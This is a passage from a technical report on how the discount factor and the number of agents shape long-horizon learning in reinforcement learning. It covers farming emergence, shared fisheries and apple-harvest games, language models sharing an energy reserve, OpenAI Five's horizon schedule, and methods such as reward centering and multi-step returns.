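Here μ is the rate at which wild food grows back, κ is the intensity of harvesting and H(A) is how often people come across wild plants. In the group's example, κ is 1 and H rises from 1.0 when everyone forages to 1.4 when everyone farms. Setting the growth to zero gives a stable level of P₃ = μ/(μ + κH). At μ = 1.2, wild food covers 55% of the land if everyone forages but only 46% if everyone farms. Foraging gets harder as wild food gets rarer, so returning to it is less attractive once the population farms.

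When the group lowered μ from 1.2 to 0.8, this model jumped from almost no farming to almost nothing but farming. When they raised μ again, it switched back only above a second, higher threshold.

The mathematical model and the trained agents behave alike in this respect, but the causes may differ. In the simulation, only the policies carry over from one episode to the next, while the model has no episodes, so the state of the land carries over. The model also has no learning or discounting. People in it adopt whatever yields more at the moment, so a society can become locked into farming without foresight. In the model, the crop also shrinks again as wild food recovers, whereas the trained agents maintain and expand it.

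### Larger groups and copied policies

Farming appeared only in groups of up to about five agents, and larger groups kept foraging. The researchers attribute this to cheats, which eat from a field without helping to maintain it. If all the agents share the harvest equally, an agent in a group of ten bears the full burden of its sowing but gets only a tenth of the resulting crop. This is a form of the commons dilemma, in which each agent does best by leaving the work to others.

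Scarcity can't explain the failure, because adding agents to the same grid leaves less wild food for each, and in the earlier experiments less wild food encouraged farming.

The evidence for cheats is only indirect. For watering, weeding and foraging, the researchers report the highest figure of any agent. A low maximum for watering means that even the most active agent hardly farmed, so the large groups had no fields for cheats to live off. Perhaps cheating removed the incentive to farm before any field could develop. Or learning itself may have been harder, because with more agents around, more of them eat the crop at random before it sets seed, and each agent's rewards depend more on what the others do.

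The limit rose to about ten agents when each agent began an episode where it had ended the previous one. The pool is always in the same place, so agents that finished beside it could start farming without having to find it first. This may explain the improvement, but the group did not test it separately.

In another experiment, the population could change. An agent whose total reward in an episode exceeded an upper threshold was copied, along with its policy, and an agent whose total fell below a lower threshold was removed. Where conditions favoured farming, the population grew to 32, the maximum the computing budget allowed, and the amount of crop grew at an increasing rate even after the population had stopped growing. Where farming did not emerge, the population stayed at about 15. Hamon saw much the same in an earlier test, in which each new arrival briefly and slightly lowered the other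 agents' rewards.

The researchers call the copying "social learning" and regard it as a defence against cheats. However, the rule copies any agent with a high enough reward, whether or not it farms. A cheat in a farming group skips the work and should reach the threshold at least as easily as a farmer. Copying might still limit cheats indirectly, because a group with too many of them would earn less and stop growing.

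A simpler explanation is that with copying, the large group doesn't have to discover farming. A small group learns to farm, and each new agent starts with a policy that already works. If cheating were the main obstacle in large groups, many of the 32 agents should have learned to stop working as training continued. Farming survived, which suggests that large groups can sustain it once they know how, and that they mainly struggle to discover it.

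### Runs that would separate the explanations

The group tested the effect of γ but never varied the length of an episode, so it only assumed that episodes of 25 cycles are needed. An experiment could test this assumption by training agents on episodes of 1, 2, 5 and 25 cycles for the same total number of steps, with γ kept at 0.999 and wild food kept scarce.

| Episode length | Later summers that can repay the first winter's work | What it would mean if farming first appeared at this length |
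|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 0 | Something other than later harvests drives the behaviour |
| 2 cycles | 1 | Repayment in the next season is enough |
| 5 cycles | 4 | The gain has to compound for a few cycles |
| 25 cycles | 24 | The gain has to build up for many cycles |

Training would have to treat the end of each episode as a true end, because otherwise even an agent in a one-cycle episode could have a reason to sow. The test should run every trained policy for 25 cycles. As in the fertiliser task, starting some of the short episodes on fields that other agents have already worked would help separate the effect of unfamiliar conditions from that of a short-sighted objective.

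The result would also help explain why agents with γ = 0.99, which have an effective horizon of two and a half cycles, failed to learn to farm. If agents with γ = 0.999 learned to farm in episodes of only two cycles, a short horizon could not be the only reason for that failure.

Another check would take less compute because it needs no further training. Researchers could record the rewards of trained farmers and trained foragers at every step of an episode in the same world, then discount both records with each of the four values of γ. The cycle in which the farmers' discounted total overtakes the foragers' would be the payback time of farming as a whole. If the farmers were ahead at γ = 0.99, the objective would favour a farming group at that value, and the failure would have to come from learning or from each agent's incentive to leave the work to others.

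Training could then continue from the farmers' policies with γ lowered to 0.99. If the agents stopped farming, the lower γ would probably have made it unprofitable for them. If they continued, the difficulty at 0.99 would be discovering farming. The group's experiment with returning wild food used the same logic but changed the food supply instead of γ.

Runs with a single agent would remove the effect of sharing. If a lone agent with γ = 0.999 also failed to farm when wild food was plentiful, neither cheating nor theft could be the cause. For larger groups, researchers could start ten or twenty agents with copies of a farming policy and let them keep learning, without further copying or removal. Farming would break down if cheating was the main problem, but persist if the main problem was discovering how to farm.

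None of these runs would show whether the agents can wait many cycles for a first reward. Testing that would require a different crop, such as a plant that survives the winter but bears nothing for its first five cycles, giving agents no early return to learn from. At γ = 0.999, the first harvest would have 82% of its value at planting, so the objective could easily favour the plant, whereas at γ = 0.99 only 13% would remain. If agents learned to tend it at γ = 0.999, they would have discovered a strategy that brings no reward until many seasons later.

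These runs should require a manageable amount of computation. Hamon warns that large sweeps quickly become computationally demanding, but according to the description of *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, training a transformer with five million parameters for a billion steps of Craftax, a survival game, takes about six and a half hours on a single A100 graphics chip. Four agents with separate networks would take longer, but testing four episode lengths three times each requires only 12 runs, compared with 48 in the sweep of γ and wild food.

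## A shared harvest: when others may take what one agent spares

An agent that fishes a stock alone can leave a fish in the water and still catch it next year. If several agents share the stock, another may catch the fish first, and the agent that spared it gains nothing. Agents that value the future highly can therefore wipe out a stock that any one of them would have conserved if it fished alone.

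### Rivals as extra discounting

Suppose a spared unit grows by a factor of A by the next step, but the other agents leave it alone only with probability p. Taking the unit now is worth 1 and leaving it is worth γpA on average, so waiting is better only if γpA exceeds 1. The agent should therefore follow the single-owner rule with a discount factor of γp, which equals γ when there are no rivals.

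If A = 1.5 and γ = 0.95, waiting is worth 1.43 to a sole owner. If each rival independently leaves the unit alone with probability 0.9, waiting is worth 1.04 with three rivals but only 0.93 with four. With four rivals, γp is 0.62, and the effective horizon shrinks from 20 steps to fewer than three.

A higher γ can't always make up for this. Even at γ = 1, waiting is better only if p is above 1/A, which is 0.67 here, and with four rivals p is 0.66. Faster regrowth helps. In the model of *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, users preserve a shared resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it if it doesn't.

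Designers choose γ, but p depends on what the other agents have learned. If they hold back, p is high and sparing is worthwhile, but if they grab what they can, p is low and grabbing is the best reply, so either pattern can sustain itself.

The comparison with discounting is exact in the fishery where the reward is the logarithm of the catch and a sole owner catches a fraction 1−γ of the stock each year. Let n agents share that fishery, each catching the fixed fraction that is best for it given what the others catch. Together they leave a fraction

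γ/(γ + n(1−γ))

of the stock, as a sole owner with that lower discount factor would. The table assumes γ = 0.95 and A = 1.1.

| Agents | Share of the stock left each year | Yearly change in the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | +4.5% |
| 2 | 90% | −0.5% |
| 4 | 83% | −9% |
| 10 | 66% | −28% |

### Twelve agents picking apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents to pick apples in a shared space. The chance that an apple regrows on an empty site depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. The chance per step is 10% with more than four apples, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An area that the agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The game has no seasons, and the closest equivalent is the time an apple takes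 to regrow, on average 10 to 100 steps.

The default γ was 0.99. Suppose an agent reaches the last apple in an area, and each apple is worth 1. If the agent is alone, spares the apple and picks whatever grows back, each empty site nearby yields apples with a total discounted value of 0.01γ/(1−γ), or 0.99. Two such sites are enough to make the last apple worth sparing, ignoring the time spent walking. If there is a 5% chance at each step that somebody else takes the apple, the agent's discount factor is in effect 0.94. Each site is then worth only 0.16, so it takes seven sites to justify sparing the apple. The true number would be higher, because rivals would also pick some of the new apples.

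With no other agents harvesting, an agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, learned from its own rewards to harvest sustainably on a small map. It came close to the best possible route, while an agent moving at random sometimes picked every apple on the map.

For groups, Perolat and colleagues used a larger map that one agent could not strip bare but several easily could. Each agent learned separately from its own observations and rewards. The agents could also fire a beam that removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing it brought no reward and being hit brought no penalty, apart from the lost time. Four measures tracked the group:

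- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per step.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. If they harvest evenly through the episode, it is about 500, and it falls if they use up the apples early.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, of the agents' rewards.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, and falls when agents hit each other more often.

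For about the first 900 episodes of training, the agents were so clumsy that apples stayed plentiful. As they learned to head for dense patches, they began to pick apples faster than the apples regrew. At the worst point, all the apples were gone by about step 500 of an episode, and the group collected less than half as many as it had when every agent moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their starting levels.

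Restraint probably contributed little to the recovery. The agents had learned to use the beam, at first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. This kept some agents out of play at all times, so fewer were harvesting at once. In a comparison without the beam, the group often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

The early collapse does not prove that the agents had become worse at their own objective, because all four measures ignore discounting. At γ = 0.99, rewards after step 500 make up less than 1% of the discounted return from the start of the episode, so an agent could raise that return by picking faster early on, even as efficiency fell. The loss counts for more in later decisions, since at step 400 a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its value. But an agent could not have avoided the loss unless the others also held back, and much of the benefit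 of any apple it spared would have gone into their rewards, which its own learning algorithm could not use.

In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues changed the risk from rivals more directly by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it generally kept the apples healthy, and it earned more than they did. The rest of the map was usually stripped. The territory made a spared apple more likely to still be there later, but the beam also changed other things, such as how much competition the agent faced for ripe apples.

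When all agents had the beam, walls that made an area easier to defend led to more inequality. Using the beam to protect the apples had also become a commons dilemma. In one late-training comparison, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, but the group earned most when seven agents did not use it.

### When everyone suffers from a collapse

A threat to the whole group can also make restraint worthwhile, without territories or punishment. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*. In their game, the environment is either prosperous or degraded. An actor that cooperates gives up more than it immediately gets back, so a short-sighted actor defects. But defection makes the environment more likely to collapse into the degraded state, and everyone then suffers until it recovers.

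A simplified version with two actors shows where the threshold in γ comes from. The payoffs are from a worked example in *Ecological Public Good*, Barfuss Lab's code for the game. In the prosperous state, each actor gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −2. An actor therefore immediately gains g = 2 by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose that each defector adds h = 0.1 to the chance of collapse, actors in the degraded state have no choice and get −4 per step, and the environment recovers with probability u = 0.1 per step.

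If the other actor always cooperates, a collapse costs D = 5 for every step until recovery, because the actor gets −4 instead of 1. The discounted total is D/(1 − γ(1−u)). Cooperating is worthwhile if the added risk of this loss outweighs the immediate gain:

γhD/(1 − γ(1−u)) > g, or γ > g/(hD + g(1−u)).

With these numbers, each actor does best to cooperate if the other does, provided γ is above a threshold of 0.87. But if the other always defects, defecting remains the best reply at every γ below 1, because a collapse is likely anyway and prosperity is worth less. Above the threshold, the tragedy therefore becomes a coordination problem, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Barfuss Lab's own example, which lets actors choose in the degraded state as well as the prosperous one, is also a coordination problem at γ = 0.9.

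If each actor instead loses 10 per step in the degraded state, cooperating with a cooperator is worthwhile above γ = 0.69, and cooperating with a defector above 0.83. Above the second threshold, cooperation is best whatever the other actor does, which Barfuss, Donges and colleagues call a comedy of the commons. However, if the loss stays at 4 and the environment recovers with probability 0.5 per step, the formula gives a threshold above 1, so no γ is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, even with a cooperator.

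In larger groups, cooperation is stable only if each actor would lose more from a collapse. In this example, γ is 0.9 and the chance of collapse when everyone defects stays at 20%, so each actor's influence on that chance shrinks as the group grows. For cooperation to be stable, each actor must lose about 3 per step in the degraded state in a group of two, 45 in a group of ten and 520 in a group of 100. This matches the paper's general result that in large groups the required loss, divided by the number of actors, approaches a fixed value.

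These thresholds rest on strong assumptions. The environment has only two states, and no actor harvests a stock that regrows. The actors also can't bargain, punish or build reputations. According to an exercise for *Dynamic Interactions*, a chapter of Barfuss's online course, the model leaves these out on purpose to isolate the effect of sharing an environment. The learners in the paper follow idealised equations instead of learning from noisy experience. Joosten (2011), in *Social Dilemmas, Time Preferences and Technology Adoption in a Commons Problem*, had already found that discounting can also change the type of dilemma in a fishery, where fishers choose between a harmless technique and one with large immediate catches.

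Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive similar thresholds for learners that sometimes act at random. In one of their games, two agents can each pay a cost c to give the other a benefit, which is b_A in a productive environment and b_B in a degraded one. Any defection degrades the environment, and only mutual cooperation restores it. Cooperating in both states is stable if

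γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

With c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1.5, the threshold is 0.67. Cooperating only in the productive state is stable above 0.33, but a single random defection can end this cooperation. In simulations that began with everyone defecting, the agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states.

Their result for groups shows that patience may help little once a group is large. Suppose that the group's contributions quadruple in the productive state and grow by half in the degraded one before being shared out. Cooperation in both states is then stable only if the group has fewer than 4 + 2.5γ members. That allows five members at γ = 0.5 and six at γ = 0.9, but never seven. The farming society also lost its farmers when it had more than about five agents, although the reasons remain unclear.

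Agents that can sustain cooperation may still be unable to restore it. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) analyses a game in which any defection leads to a degraded state without rewards, and the environment recovers by chance. Without exploration, agents with a high enough γ can keep cooperating, but they may go on defecting if a disturbance pushes their policies too far toward defection. Some exploration helps because the agents then cooperate with each other more often and experience the later benefits again.

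### Taking turns by a shared signal

Even agents that would all gain from holding back have to agree on who fishes when. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) simulated a fishery with up to 64 learners. Each learner chose how much effort to put into fishing and observed only its own past actions and rewards, not the fish stock or the other agents. The catch per unit of effort fell as fish became scarcer, and the fish left after each harvest reproduced.

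Danassis and colleagues proved that the best policy for a sole owner who does not discount the future switches between maximum effort and none. Independent agents can't easily imitate this. Suppose eight agents want exactly one of them to fish at each step, and each fishes with probability 1/8. Nobody fishes on 34% of steps, and two or more fish on 26%. If they all see a number that cycles from one to eight, each can learn to fish on a different number, so that exactly one fishes at each step.

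Danassis and colleagues gave the agents such a signal, a repeating sequence of integers with no built-in connection to the fishery. The agents learned to take turns, to vary their effort with the signal and to leave fallow periods for the stock to recover. On average, their total income rose by 258% across the environments tested, the range of environments in which they could fish sustainably widened by 46%, and they learned 13% faster where fish were scarce.

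The signal left the rewards and the learning algorithm unchanged, and agents could have ignored it. So at least some of the failures without it probably came from poor coordination or learning rather than too low a γ. The signal does not remove the temptation to fish out of turn, but a stable rota makes it easier to predict how much of the spared stock will survive. Real fishers can already use the calendar as such a signal.

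### Language models sharing an energy reserve

Language models can manage a shared stock without any training on the task, so their behaviour is a different kind of evidence from that of trained agents. A trained agent's policy reflects a known discount factor γ and many episodes in which the stock collapsed, whereas a language model has to infer the consequences of overuse from a description of the situation.

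An early test was GovSim (2024), a simulation in which groups of language model agents share a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve it, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026). In their own study, these researchers examine how scarce the resource must be before groups fail and whether self-interest is enough to explain the failure.

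Four copies of the same model each play a household that produces energy by day and needs more at night. They can use their own batteries, cut flexible demand, and add to or draw from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and regrows logistically, like the fish in the earlier sections. Households must take any other energy they need from the grid, which counts as a failure of service. The models are instructed to maintain their own service and warned that heavy use can reduce future capacity for everyone, but they aren't asked to cooperate or to protect the reserve. They can't communicate, and they aren't told that the run ends after 24 rounds.

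After using their own supplies, the four households need a total of 11 kWh per round. The table shows how far the reserve was below half its capacity on average, as a share of half capacity. The last two columns give the same figure for computed policies of self-interested users with two values of γ.

| Largest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested, γ = 0.90 | Self-interested, γ = 0.95 |
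|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow as fast as they needed, and overused it when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs nearly emptied the reserve, and over 90% of the grid energy was used in the second half of the run. Each household could have covered its share of the shortfall that caused this by using about 0.46 kWh less per night, under 5% of its demand.

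In the computed policies, the presence of rivals acts like an added discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.90 in the scarcest condition, a planner acting for the whole group keeps the reserve at a sustainable level, while self-interested users with the same γ drain it. From γ = 0.94, self-interested users preserve it too. These results are approximate because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues considered only policies that contribute, cut and request fixed fractions, and used a search that was not guaranteed to find an exact equilibrium.

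The models drained the reserve about as much as self-interested users with γ between 0.90 and 0.92. They don't necessarily discount the future at this rate, because they might have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate. The results are consistent with any of these explanations. More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10, so at least some of its overuse was probably a failure to think through the consequences. The other two models did not improve significantly. None of the models could learn from an earlier collapse, as Perolat and colleagues' agents did over thousands of episodes.

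Training a language model on group rewards, a seemingly more direct remedy, may not sustain cooperation on its own. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tests of a small model trained this way, including a game it was not trained on, in which agents can contribute to a common pool. At training step 100, average contributions without punishment reached 81% of what the agents had. They fell to 31% at step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout.

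## Dota 2 and later work: lengthening the horizon during training

OpenAI faced the difficulty of learning with a high γ at large scale when it trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. The team lengthened the effective horizon during training, and the system beat the world champions in April 2019.

### A game of 20,000 steps

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the system acts on every fourth frame, or once every 0.133 seconds, which makes about 20,000 steps per game. At 40 steps per year, that would be 500 seasonal cycles. The game has no seasons, but a hero can still invest, either by spending time collecting gold to become stronger later or by giving up gold now to help the team take control of the map.

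In June 2018, when the system had started to beat amateur teams, OpenAI (2018) reported raising the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during its latest training run. The run that beat the champions began a few days later and reached a longer horizon. Berner and colleagues report that its effective horizon rose from 60 seconds of game time to 840 seconds by the end. The table converts the horizons of both runs into steps. The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight.

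| Stage of training | γ | Half-life | Half-life in steps | Effective horizon in steps | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 run, start | 0.998 | 46 seconds | 346 | 500 | almost 0 |
| June 2018 run, end | 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 2,310 | 3,333 | 0.2% |
| Champion run, start | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 312 | 450 | almost 0 |
| Champion run, end | 0.99984 | 10 minutes | 4,370 | 6,300 | 4% |

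Even at the end of training, discounting left a victory with only 4% of its full weight at the start of the game. The agents also received rewards during the game, for example for collecting resources and killing enemy heroes.

To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though each further increase helped less.

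PPO can therefore improve an agent by counting rewards thousands of steps away. With λ = 0.95, direct credit reached only about 20 steps, or less than three seconds, so almost all the credit for later rewards must have passed through the value estimate. The experiment is weaker evidence about strategies that bring no early reward, because the agent earns rewards for gold and kills throughout the game. A script also chose which items the heroes bought, so the agent didn't learn to make that investment decision. And because every version started from a skilled agent, the experiment doesn't show whether training at a long horizon from the beginning would have worked worse.

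A second training run, called Rerun, started from scratch with the final versions of the game and training code. Its horizon rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet it won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five's last horizon increase, to 840 seconds, was therefore not necessary to reach that level.

By the championship match, OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or 6.7 × 10²² operations. This figure counts only the updates to the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Rerun needed about 150 petaflop/s-days. Its batch size and number of updates imply that it learned from more than 1.5 trillion steps, over a thousand times as many as the farming society. The long horizon can't account for all of this computation, since Dota 2 also has hidden enemies and thousands of possible actions at each step.

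### What a higher γ does to learning

A high γ makes returns noisier, value estimates larger and bootstrapping errors more harmful. The table illustrates each effect with a simple example.

| γ | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the return, if each reward varies independently by 1 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 22 | 41 |
| Typical value estimate, if the average reward is 1 per step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,333 |
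| Error in the value estimate, if every update is 0.01 too high | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 33 |

A longer horizon makes the return noisier because the return adds up more rewards, each with some randomness. Making the horizon ten times as long makes the variance about ten times as large, so the agent needs about ten times as many episodes to estimate the average return equally well. If bad luck persists, as in a drought, the variance grows even faster.

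Value estimates grow with the horizon because they include the average reward for every step within it, whatever the agent does now. Suppose a farming agent earns an average reward of 1 per 40-step year, and sowing gives a reward of −0.5 now and 1 a year later. At γ = 0.99, the value estimate is about 2.5 and sowing adds 0.17 to it, or 7%. At γ = 0.999, sowing adds 0.46 to an estimate of about 25, which is less than 2%. Sowing is now worth more, but a 2% error in the network's estimates may hide the benefit. The estimates also usually start near zero, so they have to increase more during training.

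Errors accumulate because bootstrapping trains each value estimate on the next one. An error at one step is multiplied by γ and added to the new error at the step before. If every step adds an error of 0.01 with the same sign, the total approaches 0.01/(1−γ). These errors can change the agent's choices because they differ between situations, whereas an equal error everywhere would not. They also don't reliably cancel, because choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value is overestimated.

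These effects may have contributed to the predator's failure to hunt at γ = 0.999.

### When a lower γ gives a better policy

When an agent has little data, training with a lower γ can produce a better policy, even when the policy is judged at the higher γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as overfitting, the mistake of treating accidents in the data as real patterns. If the rewards are known, normally only one policy can be the best at γ = 0. As γ rises, the best policy depends more on how actions change the environment, so more policies could be the best. Near γ = 1, almost any policy could be the best in some environment. With a high γ and only a few years of records, one lucky harvest can make a useless practice look like a good long-term investment.

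Suppose we judge a policy by a discount factor γ₀, but the agent plans with a lower γ, using an environment model that it has estimated from n samples of each action in each situation. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(C/n).

R is the largest possible reward, and C grows slowly with the number of situations, actions and candidate policies. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when γ = γ₀. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the second term at least 100 times as large, and canceling that increase would take at least 10,000 times as much data. The formula describes the worst case, so most real problems should need far less data.

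Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random environments with ten situations and two actions each. They judged policies at γ₀ = 0.99 and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 on average. They found a similar pattern in a planning program that looked ahead by simulation, where the best search depth was limited and increased with the number of simulations. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extends this work to agents that see only part of their situation.

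Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for some common bootstrapping methods, lowering γ has the same effect as penalising large value estimates. Apart from a rescaling of rewards and learning rate, a penalty of w times the squared value estimate turns a discount factor of γ₀ into

γ₀/(1 + 2w).

A penalty weight of 0.0045 lowers the effective discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99. A designer who keeps γ high but adds such a penalty to stabilise learning could accidentally make the agent short-sighted.

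In tests on simulated robots, Amit and colleagues limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer and measured the total reward without discounting. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values were generally better with less data, though the results varied widely between robots.

A lower γ stops helping when it changes which strategy is best. The slow investment in the first section, for example, is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.9955, so an agent that plans with γ = 0.99 will reject it no matter how much data it has. The random environments of Jiang and colleagues probably contained few such investments, because each action led to one of five situations at random and its effects faded quickly.

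Choosing γ is harder for farms and fish stocks because they change slowly. Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ improved value estimates most in slowly changing environments, where a short record covers less of what can happen. But they also cite a 2001 result by Sham Kakade that a lower γ distorts the long-run objective more in such environments than in quickly changing ones. Limited data therefore give the strongest reason to lower γ in the same environments where doing so is most likely to rule out a good long-term strategy.

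### Raising γ in stages and combining horizons

A schedule like OpenAI's is meant to combine the benefits of low and high γ. At a low γ, the agent quickly learns useful value estimates for the near future. When γ rises, it keeps these estimates and only has to add the value of more distant rewards. The analysis of Jiang and colleagues also supports raising γ as data accumulate. Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch had already shown the benefit of such a schedule in 1997.

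The agent may settle into a short-sighted routine before γ rises. Agents that have learned to forage at γ = 0.99 may keep foraging at 0.999 if they have never tried sowing. Training schedules often reduce exploration over time, which increases this risk. Rerun's schedule, for example, cut the exploration bonus by a factor of ten. A gradual increase in γ therefore seems best suited to strategies that the agent already partly follows, such as sparing a few fish.

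Raising γ also increases the scale of the value estimates. The typical estimate is 500 times the average reward at γ = 0.998 and 3,333 times at γ = 0.9997. OpenAI Five probably avoided most of this growth, because OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. The system played mainly against itself, so its average reward after this subtraction must have been close to zero.

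An agent can also learn several horizons at once instead of moving from one to the next. TD(Δ), a method published by Joshua Romoff and colleagues in 2019, splits a long-horizon value estimate into a short-horizon estimate and a series of corrections for longer horizons. The agent can then learn the short-horizon estimate quickly, without waiting for the corrections.

Samiei and colleagues let the agent choose between horizons according to its situation. Their agent keeps a separate table of action values for each of several discount factors. A small gating network assigns each table a weight, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest weighted average. The network adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors in this combined estimate, calculated at γ = 1. The designer no longer has to pick a γ for each task, but has still chosen the undiscounted total reward as the goal.

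They tested the agent on three grid tasks in turn, with 4,000 episodes of each:

- In the foraging task from the first section, short horizons worked best.
- In a task where the agent had to reach a distant goal without touching lava, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well.
- In a task with a jackpot that disappeared after a time limit and some small rewards that did not, the best horizon was 128 steps.

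The agent scored 36 to 40 out of a possible 40 points, close to the best results with a single γ. It always reached the 36-point jackpot but often missed some small rewards. In five of the runs, the gating network favoured discount factors that did worse on their own in this task. The test was also easier than a real change of environment would be, because the researchers chose a learning rate for each task and restarted exploration at every switch.

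### Subtracting the average reward

The growth in value estimates has a direct remedy. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtract the average reward from every reward before the agent learns from it. Their method builds on a result that David Blackwell published in 1962, which splits the value of a situation s into

V(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + D(s) + a remainder,

where r̄ is the average reward per step. D(s) is the total by which future rewards exceed or fall short of that average, starting from s, and the remainder vanishes as γ approaches 1. Only the term r̄/(1−γ) grows without limit, and it is the same in every situation, so it can't affect which action is best. Subtracting r̄ from the rewards removes it.

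In one example, an agent cycles through three situations and gets a reward of 3 only when it leaves the first. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the first situation's value from 6.15 to 101.01. With centred rewards, which have the average reward subtracted, the value only changes from 1.15 to 1.01. The gap between the best and worst situations stays close to 2 in every case, so without centring, at the higher γ, the network has to learn a difference of 2 between numbers near 100.

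Naik and colleagues update a running average of the rewards at every step. With this method, errors in the value estimates fell much faster in a test with seven situations in a row, especially at the higher γ, though the final error was slightly larger because the average kept shifting. In a queue-management task, Q-learning with centred rewards maintained its performance as γ approached 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) applied a version of the method to simulated robots and reports that reward per step improved by 10.76% on average.

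The running average is less reliable when the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy collected. If the average is wrong by k, every value estimate is off by k/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues therefore also developed a version that updates the average using temporal-difference errors instead of the rewards alone.

Centring, like the average-reward objective, suits environments that continue indefinitely. It needs more care when the agent can end an episode early. After the subtraction, the agent receives a negative reward at every step of a winter without food, so dying in autumn could give a higher total reward than surviving until spring. Centring also leaves the random variation in the rewards unchanged and doesn't shorten the chain of estimates between the harvest and the sowing.

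### Shortening the path from reward to action

Multi-step returns shorten this chain. Instead of bootstrapping after a single reward, the agent learns from the next n rewards and the value estimate after them:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ).

If n is 40, a harvest one year after sowing can affect the estimated value of sowing in a single update. A reward 1,000 steps away needs 25 updates instead of 1,000, which leaves fewer chances for errors to enter. But the n rewards also depend on the agent's actions in between. If old data come from an agent that ate its seedlings, a 40-step return underestimates the value of sowing for a more careful agent.

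*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of bootstrapping with an artificial task called combination-lock. The agent moves along a row of 256 to 4,096 states, each with two actions. The correct action moves it one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the end, and γ is 1. The agent learned from a fixed dataset that covered the whole row, so exploration could not be the obstacle. As the row got longer, one-step DQN's performance fell faster than a 64-step version's, and the one-step version's value estimates had larger errors. Both versions had the same correct values to learn, but the 64-step version bootstrapped a sixty-fourth as often.

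OpenAI Five provides a similar example. As well as choosing actions, its network predicted the probability of winning. It trained on segments of 256 steps, and only the last segment of a game contained the result. In all earlier segments, the training target was the network's own prediction at the segment's end. Information about the result therefore had to travel back through almost 80 segments, without discounting, to reach the start of the game. The predictions still became more accurate as training continued.

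Another approach carries value straight back to an event that the agent remembers. In *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), Chia-Chun Hung and colleagues gave an agent a memory of past events. When the agent strongly recalls an event, the algorithm adds the current value estimate to the reward at the time of that event. The credit skips the steps in between and the noise in their rewards. This helped agents learn, for example, to pick up a key that became useful only after a long interval of unrelated rewards. It also changes the objective, because the transported value avoids most of the discounting for the delay. For farming, the method would work only if the agent recalled the sowing when it later benefited from the crop, and it may have no reason to do so if the ripe plants are in plain view.

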